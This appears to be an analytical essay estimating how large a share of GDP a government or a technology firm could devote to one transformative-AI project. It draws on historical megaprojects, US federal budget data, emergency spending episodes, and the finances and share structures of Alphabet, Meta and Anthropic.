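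Comparisons with past projects depend on which ones people remember. The B-29 bomber rarely appears in them, though it was the most expensive American project of the Second World War, at about $3 billion according to Wellerstein. If its spending followed the same yearly pattern as the Manhattan Project's, it peaked at about 0.6% of GDP. Gross and Sampat (2020) write in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people discussing wartime research usually invoke the Manhattan Project rather than the government office that started it and dozens of other programmes.

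The less successful projects in these sources took smaller shares of GDP than the famous successes, though a forgotten failure could in principle have been larger. The American military research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on an early attempt at what Levin and Maas regard as general AI. That was 0.003% of GDP in 1983. Federal research on energy technology, which many people consider less successful than Apollo, cost more in total ($118 billion against $98 billion, in 2008 dollars). But that spending was spread over 35 years and never exceeded about 0.1% of GDP in a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. These small shares aren't surprising, since a government with doubts about a project is unlikely to spend 1% of GDP on it.

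Projects that never started matter more for forecasting. In 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible but too expensive, risky and slow to justify a full programme. Wellerstein thinks the United States could easily have decided the same way. American science administrators were sceptical until British scientists persuaded them, and Roosevelt then approved the programme, apparently without consulting anyone outside a small circle. The Manhattan Project's 0.43% is therefore what one state spent after an unlikely decision to go ahead, while Germany spent almost nothing on the same opportunity.

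The fact that a government built something also doesn't show that it spent a sensible amount. Flyvbjerg argues that large projects routinely exceed their budgets, and that the worst ones get built through a "survival of the unfittest".

Judging by these projects, a rich state can spend at least about half a per cent of its GDP on one project in a year, or slightly more if the B-29 estimate is right. Cotra's 1% is a modest extrapolation from that, and none of these cases shows that a government couldn't spend more.

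## How much can a government redirect after welfare, defence and interest?

The American federal government has no spare revenue for a new project. In fiscal 2026, which ended in September, it collected $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Benefits and interest used up all the revenue, so the government was in effect borrowing to pay for everything else, including the armed forces. To fund a large AI project, it would have to cut other spending, raise taxes or borrow more.

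### The federal budget

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a nonpartisan agency that forecasts the budget for Congress. It divides spending into mandatory spending, which continues under standing law unless Congress changes it; discretionary spending, which Congress votes on each year; and interest. The figures below come from CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (February 2026), and percentages are shares of GDP.

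| | 2025, actual | 2026, projected | 2026, in dollars | 2036, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.2% | 17.5% | $5,596 billion | 17.8% |
| Social Security (public pensions) | 5.2% | 5.2% | $1,666 billion | 5.9% |
| Major health programmes | 6.0% | 6.0% | $1,908 billion | 6.7% |
| Other mandatory spending | 2.5% | 3.0% | $955 billion | 2.5% |
| Net interest | 3.2% | 3.3% | $1,039 billion | 4.6% |
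| Defence | 2.9% | 2.8% | $885 billion | 2.4% |
| Other discretionary spending | 3.2% | 3.1% | $996 billion | 2.4% |
| Deficit | 5.8% | 5.8% | $1,853 billion | 6.7% |

In 2026, revenue was $193 billion below the February projection and the deficit was $140 billion above it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Debt Surges 105% in a Decade to $40.2T* (2026). CBO's final figure for the deficit was 6.2% of GDP, compared with a 50-year average of 3.8% (Pringle, *After a summer of reorganizing public debt*, 2026).

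The $140 billion forecasting error was about 0.44% of GDP, almost exactly the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. In budgetary terms, a project of that size would therefore be no bigger than an ordinary error in a forecast made partway through the year.

The economists Eugene Steuerle and Tim Roeper devised a measure of how much revenue is still uncommitted, which they call the fiscal democracy index:

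**Index = (revenue − mandatory spending − net interest) ÷ revenue**

For 2025 the index is (5,235 − 4,168 − 970) ÷ 5,235, or 1.9%. CBO hasn't yet published the final split between mandatory and discretionary spending for 2026, but Poleg's *Policy Optionality Index* estimates mandatory spending by subtracting interest and projected discretionary spending from the total. This gives an index of about −2% for 2026, with an uncertainty of about half a percentage point. Tax Policy Center's *The Federal Government on Autopilot* says that 2009 was the first year in which existing commitments took every dollar of revenue. A deep recession was the cause then, but Steuerle's *Our Fiscal Situation Threatens Democracy, Not Just The Economy* points out that the index is now about zero at full employment. CBO's projections imply that it will fall to −10% by 2036.

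Even with an index of zero, the government could still fund something new by redirecting some of its discretionary spending, which was about $1.9 trillion in 2026. The index treats tax rates as fixed and ignores borrowing, so it understates what a determined government could do. But it overstates the money available in one way, because it counts the whole defence budget as uncommitted. It's a good measure of what current law leaves uncommitted, but not of the most a state could spend.

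### What would one per cent of GDP displace?

GDP in fiscal 2026 was about $32 trillion, so a whole project costing 1% of it would need $320 billion a year. The government could raise that sum in any of these ways:

| Source of the money | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Defence | Cut by 36% |
| Other discretionary spending | Cut by 32% |
| All discretionary spending, evenly | Cut by 17% |
| Social Security | Cut by 19% |
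| Individual income tax | Raise 12% more revenue |
| Borrowing | Deficit rises from 6.2% to 7.2% of GDP |

Auerbach and Gale (2026) imply similar amounts. They calculate that the federal government needs a budget correction of 2.33% of GDP, equivalent to a 27% increase in income tax revenue or a 20% cut in spending other than Social Security, Medicare (health care for the old) and interest. At the same ratios, raising 1% of GDP would require a 12% increase or a 9% cut. Funding for the AI project would be in addition to this correction.

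A 12% rise in income tax revenue would be painful but economically feasible, since many rich countries tax far more heavily than the United States. Borrowing is easier politically, and in the short run the amounts would be small compared with what the government already borrows. Pringle reports that the government ran a deficit of $409 billion in October 2026 alone, more than the project would cost in a year, though that figure includes some payments due in November.

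The cost of borrowing builds up later. If the government borrowed 1% of GDP for the project every year for ten years, its debt would be roughly 10% of GDP higher than otherwise, or 130% instead of the 120% that CBO projects for 2036. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower federal debt, cites a CBO estimate that each extra percentage point of debt relative to GDP raises ten-year interest rates by 0.02 points. Gimbel (2026) told the Senate that laws passed since 2015 had raised projected debt by 49 points and long-term rates by 0.97 points, which is nearly the same ratio.

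Adding 10% of GDP to the debt would therefore raise interest rates by about 0.2 percentage points. At a rate of 4.6%, interest on the new debt would cost 0.46% of GDP a year, and the higher rate would add another 0.24% once the government had refinanced its older debt. The government would have to keep paying the total, 0.7% of GDP a year, after the project ended. CBO estimates that each dollar of extra deficit also reduces private investment by 33 cents, some of which might have gone to AI.

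Changes in interest rates could easily affect the budget more than the project would. If rates stayed 1.5 points above CBO's February forecast through 2036, they would add $6 trillion to deficits, or about $550 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Congressional Budget Office Puts Higher-Rate Deficit Cost at $6 Trillion* (2026). Part of that increase in rates has already happened. Collection Industry News' *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%* (2026) reports that ten-year rates rose above 5% after the war with Iran began, whereas CBO had expected 4.1% for the year. Higher rates also reach the budget quickly, because the government has to refinance more than $10 trillion of debt within 12 months.

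### The budget that paid for Apollo

Apollo competed for money in a very different budget. The table uses yearly data from *President's FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

| Share of GDP | Fiscal 1966 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Mandatory spending | 4.5% | 13.7% |
| Net interest | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Left for everything else | 11.1% | 0.3% |
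| Discretionary spending | 11.5% | 6.2% |
| Deficit | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Steuerle–Roeper index | 66% | 2% |

Apollo cost 0.44% of GDP in 1966, or 4% of the money the US government had left after mandatory spending and interest. In 2025, all the money left after those two expenses was less than 0.44% of GDP.

US defence spending left enough money for Apollo, even during the Vietnam War. Defence took 7.8% of GDP in 1966, according to *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2004, Historical Tables*, but revenue still covered other discretionary spending of about 3% of GDP.

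Mandatory spending and interest have grown by 11.2 percentage points of GDP since then, mostly because Social Security and health programmes grew from 2.7% of GDP to 11.4%. Cuts to discretionary spending covered 5.4 points of the increase, extra borrowing covered another 5.4, and higher revenue covered only 0.5. Most of the discretionary cuts were in defence. CBO makes the same observation about the years from 1973 to 2012.

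A government can regain room in its budget, though it took the US a decade and some luck to do so. In CRS's data, the index rose from 27% in 1990 to 42% in 2000, because revenue rose from 17.5% to 20.0% of GDP while mandatory spending and interest fell slightly. CRS credits the surpluses of those years to legal limits on spending, strong growth, payroll taxes from a large generation in its highest-earning years, and the end of the Soviet Union.

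### Why are these claims hard to cut?

The word "mandatory" is slightly misleading, because Congress can change the benefit formulas at any time, as the Peter G. Peterson Foundation notes it did for Social Security in 1983. But if Congress does nothing, the payments continue and usually grow. Steuerle argues that this reverses the constitution's checks and balances, because people once needed the agreement of both chambers and the president to add new spending and now need it to restrain existing spending. An AI project that depended on yearly votes would be at a disadvantage against programmes that continue without them.

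Ageing makes the benefits more expensive each year. CBO expects deaths to exceed births in the United States from 2030, after which all population growth would come from immigration. It projects that between 2026 and 2036 annual spending will rise by 0.7% of GDP for Social Security and 0.9% for Medicare. The combined increase of 1.6% of GDP is larger than the 1% project and does not require a vote in Congress.

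Roughly 70 million people receive Social Security, and most other adults expect to. They have planned their retirement around it and would notice a cut immediately, whereas nobody knows who would gain most from a public AI project. A politician who moved money from pensions to AI would therefore anger many voters and could not count on others for support.

Governments have already cut defence, the obvious source of discretionary money, from 7.8% of GDP to under 3%, and now face pressure to increase it. CRS reports that the president's request for 2027 includes $1,115 billion of discretionary defence funding and $388 billion of mandatory funding. Together these would be about 4.5% of GDP if spent in one year, excluding the cost of the war with Iran. Congress may not grant the full request. The request could help an AI project as well as compete with it for money, because the mandatory part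 includes $101 billion for research and development across the defence department.

Interest is the hardest of the claims to cut, because the government cannot reduce it by law without defaulting. It took 9% of federal revenue in 2021 and 19% in 2026. Riedl (2026) projects 31% by 2036, assuming that Congress extends expiring tax cuts and that President Trump's tariffs end after 2028.

### A welfare state, China and a Gulf oil state

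Europe's welfare states collect much more revenue than the United States, but have committed much more of it. French public spending at all levels of government is about 57% of GDP, compared with a little under 40% in the United States. More than half of French spending goes on pensions, health care and other social protection. France therefore has less room to raise taxes than the United States, and its deficit is already well above the 3% of GDP that EU rules allow.

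*An index of fiscal democracy* (Streeck and Mertens, 2010) applies the idea behind Steuerle and Roeper's measure to Germany as well as the United States. Streeck and Mertens argue that old policies, benefit claims and public debt take up a growing share of tax revenue. Germany has more room to borrow than France, since its public debt is only a little over 60% of GDP, but its constitution limits new borrowing.

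The EU could not easily take over this spending from its members, because its common budget is about 1% of their combined output. A project costing 1% of the EU's GDP, or $228 billion, would double that budget. The money would have to come mainly from the 27 national budgets, or from joint borrowing that every member approved.

China's main public budget spends a little over a fifth of GDP, and the official defence budget takes less than 1.5% of GDP. Pensions for rural residents are very small. But the main budget leaves out much of the spending and lending that the state directs. Local governments have separate funds that depend heavily on selling land rights, and they own companies that borrow to build roads and industrial parks. State-owned banks also lend to industries the government favours. The leadership can therefore start a large programme without finding the money in the main budget.

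This makes China more flexible than its budget shows, though land sales have fallen sharply since 2021 and the local companies have large debts to repay. Some of this money is lent or invested, and the recipients are supposed to pay it back. Adding it to budget spending without subtracting repayments would overstate how much the state puts in.

The United Arab Emirates is an extreme example of a government with money outside its budget. Abu Dhabi's main state funds held more than $1.5 trillion in 2025, nearly three times the country's yearly output. Most residents are foreign workers with no claim to a state pension, and a few rulers decide how to use the money. If the funds sold 5% of their assets each year, they could spend $75 billion annually, around 13% of GDP, which is a larger share than any large democracy could put into one project in peacetime.

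But $75 billion is only 0.23% of American GDP. A small rich state can commit a much larger share of its output than the United States and still spend far less than the United States would by committing 1%. Saudi Arabia has a larger economy, but its state fund has put most of its money into domestic companies and building projects, which are harder to sell.

### What changes in an emergency?

All of these limits assume that politics goes on as usual. American spending has gone far beyond them in emergencies:

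| Episode | What rose | Before | Peak | Main source of extra money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | Defence | 1.7% of GDP (1940) | 38% (1944) | Taxes and borrowing |
| Late Cold War | Defence | 4.6% (1979) | 6.0% (1986) | Borrowing |
| After the attacks of 11 September 2001 | Defence | 2.9% (2001) | 4.6% (2010) | Borrowing |
| Covid-19 pandemic | All federal spending | 20.9% (2019) | 30.5% (2020) | Borrowing |

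The wartime figure of 38% is the budget's defence spending in fiscal 1944 ($79 billion) divided by GDP ($209 billion). The St. Louis Fed's estimate of more than 40% uses the national accounts, which measure defence somewhat differently.

The government paid for the war partly with taxes. Federal revenue rose from about 7% of GDP in 1940 to 21% in 1944, as Congress extended the income tax to most workers and required employers to withhold it from wages. Revenue covered only about 43% of federal spending from fiscal 1942 to 1945. The government borrowed the rest, and debt peaked at 106% of GDP in 1946.

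Rationing and compulsory orders made that borrowing much easier. The government rationed petrol, tyres, sugar and meat, and stopped the production of civilian cars. Workers earned more but had less to buy, so they saved, and much of that money went into war bonds. The Federal Reserve also kept interest rates low. Factories had to put military orders first, and the government conscripted about ten million men. Money was therefore only part of how the state obtained nearly two-fifths of output. The war also began with millions of people unemployed, so output could grow very quickly. In February 2026 CBO expected unemployment of 4.6% for the year, which would leave much less slack.

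The pandemic response was fast, but it replaced lost income rather than funding a project. In one year federal spending rose by 9.7% of GDP, while revenue fell slightly. The government borrowed nearly all the extra money, and the Federal Reserve bought a large amount of government debt. Mandatory spending accounted for 8.5 points of the increase, mostly through payments to households, unemployed people and businesses, while discretionary spending rose by only 1.3 points. The government did not direct a tenth of the country's workers and materials to new work. Public orders closed many businesses but did not assign their workers to other jobs.

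The pandemic is therefore weak evidence about how much a government can build, but it does show that lenders would fund a deficit of 14.5% of GDP when interest rates were very low. They might not do so on the same terms now. Publicly held debt has risen from about 80% of GDP before the pandemic to 100% today, and CRFB (2026), a group that advocates lower deficits, expects it to pass the 1946 record by 2030.

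The two defence build-ups are probably the best comparisons for a large AI project in peacetime, or in a war fought far from home. Defence spending rose by 1.5% of GDP in the first and 1.7% in the second, without rationing or a general tax increase. Each rise took seven to nine years and paid for thousands of separate programmes. Still, they show that Congress will raise spending by more than 1% of GDP if it sees a dangerous enemy.

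Congress can also move faster than that. CRS reports that a single law in 2025 gave defence extra mandatory funding of about 0.6% of GDP, and the Department of Homeland Security about the same amount. The money covers several years, so the yearly shares are lower.

In March 2025 Germany's parliament amended the constitution to exempt most defence spending from the limit on borrowing, and allowed a €500 billion infrastructure fund to be spent over 12 years. The fund alone is roughly 1% of GDP a year. Germany was not at war, but Russia had invaded Ukraine, and many German politicians doubted that the United States would still protect Europe.

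### Does the limit stay higher afterwards?

In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), the British economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman argued that government spending in normal times is limited by how much tax people think is tolerable. A war or other upheaval makes them accept higher taxes. When it ends, spending falls, but not to its old level, because people have become used to paying more and the government has found new uses for the money. They called this the displacement effect, because the higher level of spending displaces the earlier one.

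They also described an "inspection effect", in which a war forces governments to notice social problems they had neglected. For example, when an army has to reject many recruits as unfit, the government learns how poor the population's health is.

British government spending fits the pattern. It was about an eighth of national output before the First World War, about a quarter in 1920, and well over a third in the early 1950s. American federal revenue fits too. It never returned to its 1940 level of 7% of GDP, and it has stayed between 14.5% and 20.0% every year since 1962.

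That stability is also evidence against a general rule that crises raise taxes permanently. The Vietnam War, the attacks of 2001, the financial crisis and the pandemic all happened after 1962, and none produced a lasting rise in the tax share. Steuerle points out that Congress didn't raise taxes to pay for any of this century's three big emergencies, so voters never had to get used to higher taxes. Both defence build-ups also reversed, and defence spending was back to 3.0% of GDP by 2017.

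Even the Second World War is ambiguous evidence of a lasting change in the taxes people would tolerate. *The Budget for Fiscal Year 1997, Historical Tables* puts defence and international spending in 1947 at 8.3% of GDP, interest at 1.9%, and other federal spending at only 5.3%. Other federal spending had been around 7% in 1940, when the government was still paying for Depression relief, so the war did not immediately lead to more civilian spending. Taxes may have stayed high mainly because the Cold War brought a new threat.

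Public spending can also grow substantially for peacetime reasons. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest public sectors in the world. In the United States, mandatory spending doubled from 4.5% to 9.4% of GDP between 1966 and 1975, mostly after the creation of Medicare and increases in Social Security. The displacement effect is therefore only one way for public spending to grow, and most recent American emergencies haven't caused it.

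The pandemic may even have reduced the room for new projects. Federal spending was 2.2% of GDP higher in 2025 than in 2019, but 1.4 percentage points of the increase went to interest. By contrast, Steuerle's *Five Decades Of Unsustainable Debt Growth* describes how debt fell from over 100% of GDP after the Second World War to under 25% by 1974. The government had almost three decades to restore its ability to borrow, and it has had no similar period since.

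### Could AI cause such a shift?

A race with China is the most likely reason for voters to accept large public spending on AI. Like the Moon race, it would have a named rival and a visible way to lose. But progress in AI is harder for most voters to judge than the Soviet Union's early successes in space, which were public events that anyone could understand. A frightening AI accident might instead increase support for restricting the technology.

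A large government AI project would need political consent that the Manhattan Project did not. In 1942, the US government could hide the spending inside a war budget about a hundred times as large. A project costing 1% of GDP today would equal more than a third of the defence budget, so Congress would have to debate it openly. Voters could also reasonably ask why they should pay for AI when private companies are already building it at their own expense.

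The defence build-ups and the German fund suggest that a rich country can still borrow 1% of GDP each year for a strategic purpose if its leaders agree that the danger is real. A government that wanted to spend 5% or 10% on AI would probably need conditions closer to wartime, with higher taxes and some control over private spending. Peacock and Wiseman's theory gives little reason to expect people to accept such measures for AI in peacetime, because they would bear the burden before seeing either the threat or the benefit.

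AI could also loosen the limit by making the economy grow faster. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the United States can "grow our way out" of its debt with 3% growth, according to Collection Industry News. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, disagrees because faster growth also tends to push up interest rates and raises wages, which increases Social Security payments.

Swagel's objection is strong for growth of 3% and weaker for transformative AI. If output doubled every two and a half years, as in Cotra's definition, a debt of 100% of GDP would fall to 50% of GDP in that time unless the government borrowed more. Interest rates would surely rise too, and the government would soon be paying the higher rates because a third of its debt is due for refinancing within a year. The extra revenue would arrive only after the system worked, so the government would still have to borrow to build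 it, and lenders could not be sure that the system would work.

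## Can a firm put more of its resources into one project than a government can?

A large technology company can put a far larger fraction of its resources into one project than the American government can, but its resources are so much smaller that the two might spend similar amounts. The commenter who questioned Cotra's use of national GDP made this argument about Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet doesn't have to pay for welfare or armed forces, so it could devote a much larger fraction of its resources to transformative AI. But it has far less than the whole economy, because other people's income still has to pay for those things. The commenter guessed that the two effects roughly cancel, leaving about 1% of GDP for very large projects.

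### A worked comparison

The commenter gave no calculation, so the one below uses the funding-share formula with illustrative inputs. The first two inputs for the government are close to those of the US federal budget in fiscal 2026, when spending was about 23% of GDP and a quarter of that spending was discretionary.

| | Resources ÷ GDP | Free of prior claims | Given to one project | Funding share |
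|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 23% | 25% | 10% | 0.58% |
| Firm | 1.5% | 50% | 80% | 0.60% |

In 2026 these shares of American GDP would be $187 billion and $196 billion. The firm gives the project 40% of its resources and the government gives 2.5%, a ratio of 16. The government has about 15 times the firm's resources, so the amounts are almost equal. The formula doesn't require them to be close, and other reasonable inputs give quite different answers.

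Freedom from welfare and military spending explains only part of the firm's advantage. The rest comes from concentration, because a firm can choose to do only one or two things, while a government also has to fund courts, roads and research out of its free money. In the table, which treats defence as free money, the firm's free fraction is twice the government's, and the fraction of free money that it gives to the project is eight times as large. If defence is instead treated as a prior claim, only about 13% of the government's resources are free and the project gets about 19% of them, so the firm's advantage is about fourfold in both columns.

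Doubling any input doubles the funding share, so the most important input is the one that could plausibly change the most. This table varies one input at a time:

| Input varied | Range | Funding share | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's resources | 17–35% of GDP | 0.43–0.88% | 2 |
| Government's free fraction | 5–50% | 0.12–1.15% | 10 |
| Government's fraction for the project | 1–50% | 0.06–2.9% | 50 |
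| Firm's resources | 0.5–3% of GDP | 0.2–1.2% | 6 |
| Firm's free fraction | 25–75% | 0.3–0.9% | 3 |
| Firm's fraction for the project | 20–100% | 0.15–0.75% | 5 |

The ranges are guesses, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. For the government, the result depends mostly on how much it wants the project. It could reach 1% of GDP by giving the project 17% of its free money instead of 10%. The firm is already giving the project nearly everything it can, so its size matters most. Even if it gave the project all its free money, it would spend only 0.75% of GDP. To reach 1% with the other inputs unchanged, it would need resources of 2.5% of GDP, or $815 billion a year.

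Neither funder comes near Cotra's ceiling for a single training run, which is 1% of GDP. If a whole project costs five times as much as its final run, a ratio that appears in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the firm's $196 billion project would include a run of about $39 billion. A run at that ceiling would require a project costing 5% of GDP. The government could pay for that with 87% of its free money, but it is more than three times the firm's entire resources.

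The comparison also depends heavily on the country, because a government's budget is limited by the size of its economy, even when a firm based there can sell worldwide. With the same inputs, the government of a $5 trillion economy would spend $29 billion, less than a sixth of what the firm would.

### What do Alphabet's accounts show?

Alphabet is about the size of the illustrative firm. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $357.3 billion (Infobae, *Alphabet (Google) reduce un 25% el beneficio en el tercer trimestre*, 2026). Its operating cash flow, the cash its business generated before capital expenditure, was $127.1 billion (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). Capital expenditure in those three quarters adds up to $132.0 billion.

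Operating cash flow is a fair measure of the money a company has not already committed, because it is counted after paying staff, suppliers, taxes and interest. The table shows each company's figures as a share of US GDP for the same months. The Meta column uses the company's published third-quarter accounts (Meta 2026).

| | Illustrative firm | Alphabet, January–September 2026 | Meta, July–September 2026 |
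|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ÷ US GDP | 1.5% | 1.46% | 0.79% |
| Free of prior claims | 50% | 36% | 51% |
| Capital expenditure ÷ free money | 80% | 104% | 106% |
| Capital expenditure ÷ US GDP | 0.60% | 0.54% | 0.43% |

Both companies are spending more than their businesses generate. Alphabet's share will rise by the end of the year. Rijo calculates that the company needs to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan, which would bring its 2026 total to $195–205 billion, or 0.60–0.63% of GDP.

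These shares cover the whole of Alphabet, whose equipment also runs its search engine and a cloud business that earned $30.7 billion in the third quarter. The funding share would be 0.27% of GDP if half of the nine months' capital expenditure went to one attempt to build transformative AI, and 0.11% if a fifth did. But capital expenditure leaves out the pay of AI researchers, which Alphabet counts as a running cost. Alphabet's capital expenditure was 0.14% of world output.

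Profit is a misleading measure of the money Alphabet has free to spend. Its net profit for the nine months was $200.9 billion, far more than its operating cash flow, presumably because the shares it owns in other companies rose in value. Such gains count as profit, but Alphabet can't buy chips with them unless it sells the shares. The shares can also fall in value, and in the third quarter Alphabet recorded a loss of $8.7 billion on them.

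### Are firms really free of obligations?

Alphabet spent 68% of its revenue on running costs in the third quarter. Firms have expenses to cover before they can fund a new project, but they can cut some of them much faster than a government can cut pensions.

| Prior claim | How fast can a firm reduce it? | Example from the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Within months, by dismissing staff | Meta had 15% fewer employees than a year earlier |
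| Suppliers | Quickly, except for signed contracts | Alphabet had $1.08 trillion of commitments, some lasting beyond 2031 |
| Taxes | Only by earning less or claiming more deductions | Meta set aside $3.1 billion for income tax |
| Interest and debt repayment | Not without defaulting | Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of new notes |
| Upkeep of the existing business | It can postpone some, but loses revenue later | Alphabet's equipment and buildings lost $8.4 billion of value through depreciation |
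| Dividends and share buybacks | Almost immediately | Alphabet bought back no shares |

The figure for Alphabet's commitments comes from Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

Unlike a government, a firm can end its responsibility for people, and this is the biggest difference between them. Meta's revenue grew by 26% in the year that its staff shrank by 15%. A firm may owe dismissed workers severance pay, but it doesn't have to support them afterwards. The state largely provides the unemployment benefits, retraining and health care that some of them need, so part of a firm's freedom depends on a government taking on the obligations it drops.

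A firm can also cut payments to shareholders more easily than a government can cut pensions. Alphabet was buying back shares a year earlier and stopped without asking a legislature or its customers. Meta paid $1.36 billion in dividends and similar payments in the third quarter, equal to 4% of its capital expenditure. Both companies can therefore free up little more money by cutting these payments.

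Upkeep is harder to avoid. A company that let its search engine or social network decay to pay for AI would soon lose the advertising revenue that funds the AI. Depreciation is a rough measure of how much equipment wears out, and by that measure Alphabet needed about 16% of its third-quarter capital expenditure to replace worn-out equipment. That share will probably rise as the chips it is buying now begin to age.

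Firms can have obligations to the public too. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general about social media and teenagers' mental health. That is about 13% of its planned capital expenditure for 2026.

Companies such as Alphabet also help pay for welfare and defence through their taxes. American companies pay a federal tax of 21% on their profits, and employers contribute 7.65% of most wages to Social Security and Medicare. Most working-age Americans also get their health insurance through an employer. But a company's contribution is limited, while the government has to cover whatever the total turns out to be.

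Investing can temporarily reduce the taxes a company pays. Since 2025, American law has let companies deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they start using it. A sufficiently profitable company that buys $100 billion of servers can therefore lower that year's tax bill by up to $21 billion. It pays more in later years, when it has no deductions left for those servers, but until then the government has to borrow more or collect more from others. Public money can therefore help finance a company's AI project even if the government never decided to fund it.

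A firm's own AI project can also become a prior claim on its revenue. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months. Its revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so the coming year's commitments would take all of its revenue. If Anthropic found a better approach next year, it would still have to pay for most of the computing it ordered for the current one. These commitments resemble the mandatory part of a government's budget, except that Anthropic took them on within a few years, while governments built up theirs over several decades.

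### Who can overrule management?

In an ordinary public company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders rarely vote on a particular investment, and American courts seldom overturn one if the directors were well informed and had no conflict of interest. With the board's agreement, a chief executive can therefore start a project costing tens of billions of dollars, while a president usually needs Congress to approve the money.

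Shareholders can object more quickly by selling. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell about 11% after it published its third-quarter results. The company had also missed profit forecasts, so its AI spending wasn't the only possible reason. A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise new money, although it takes no cash out of the company. After an 11% fall, a company has to sell 12% more shares to raise the same amount. It also has to give employees more shares to maintain the value of their pay, which matters at Alphabet because share-based pay came to $8.6 billion in the quarter. If the price stays low, dissatisfied shareholders may eventually try to replace the directors.

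Founders can prevent this by keeping most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has 60.6% of the votes but owns only 13.4% of the company, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). Most of his shares carry ten votes each, while the shares the public buys carry one. The other shareholders together could not stop an AI project he wanted.

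Founder control has also made it harder for Meta to raise money. In *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, Rijo (2026) describes how a committee of Meta's board negotiated with Zuckerberg over eight months and 33 meetings. Management expected to need hundreds of billions of dollars in outside funding over several years. Selling ordinary shares would have diluted Zuckerberg's votes, and he told the committee he would not support any large share sale that did so.

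Zuckerberg's majority was not in immediate danger. Based on the holdings CNA gives, Meta could sell about 1.2 billion new one-vote shares, nearly half the number it already has, before his share of the votes fell to 50%. He apparently wanted to avoid losing any significant voting power, not just his majority. He also rejected the committee's proposal that his extra votes end if he died, left the company or sold most of his stake.

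Meta will have a new class of non-voting shares from January 2027. Ordinary shareholders had no vote on this change because Zuckerberg could approve it alone, according to Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026). Meta plans to sell up to $95 billion of stock to fund AI, according to Almazora's *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (2026). That is 0.29% of American GDP in 2026, or about two-thirds of Meta's capital expenditure for the year. The new shares let Zuckerberg raise this money without giving up control.

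Alphabet already has non-voting shares, which Google created in 2014. Some shareholders sued, and the settlement required Google to pay holders of the new shares if they traded more than 1% below the voting shares. Google paid $522 million the next year. For a company of its size, that was a small price for the ability to issue shares without diluting its founders' votes.

Anthropic separated control from ownership even more completely before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the votes work:

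- A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. This share has no claim on profits, and new share sales cannot dilute it.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, holds another single share that lets it elect a majority of the board.
- Public shareholders divide at most 49.9% of the vote, however many shares they buy.

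The co-founders own only about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). If most of them can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so outsiders could not replace the whole board in one year.

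This structure protects a decision to spend less as well as one to spend more. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the company warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of that purpose. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day the company's shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to pace the training of new systems and "not bend to either business or political pressure". A founder-controlled company's funding share therefore depends on what a few people want, which makes it harder to predict from the company's accounts.

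The commenter suggested to Cotra in 2020 that a company might spend more on transformative AI than it expected to earn back, if its owners saw the project as charity or exploration. Microsoft's profits, for example, had already made one of its owners rich enough to fund a great deal of work on global development. Cotra agreed that this was possible but thought companies were more likely to spend less than would be profitable, because they might not be able to raise enough capital. Founder control makes the commenter's case easier to imagine, but it doesn't remove Cotra's constraint, since investors without votes can still refuse to buy shares.

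### How far can outside money lift a firm's spending?

A firm's income can be a very poor guide to what it can spend. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Under the formula, a firm has a funding share of zero if its running costs use up all its revenue.

In November Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from its share sale. It raised another $26 billion privately from technology companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Together these sums were over three times its revenue for the nine months, or 0.32% of American GDP. Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. If it spent this and the November money in one year, its funding share would be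 0.73% of GDP, more than either the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak.

Anthropic could do that only once. If it spread the same money over three years, it would spend about 0.24% of 2026 GDP a year, and afterwards it would need profits or new investors. A government can collect a similar amount of tax every year, so a firm's spending in its best year overstates what the firm can sustain.

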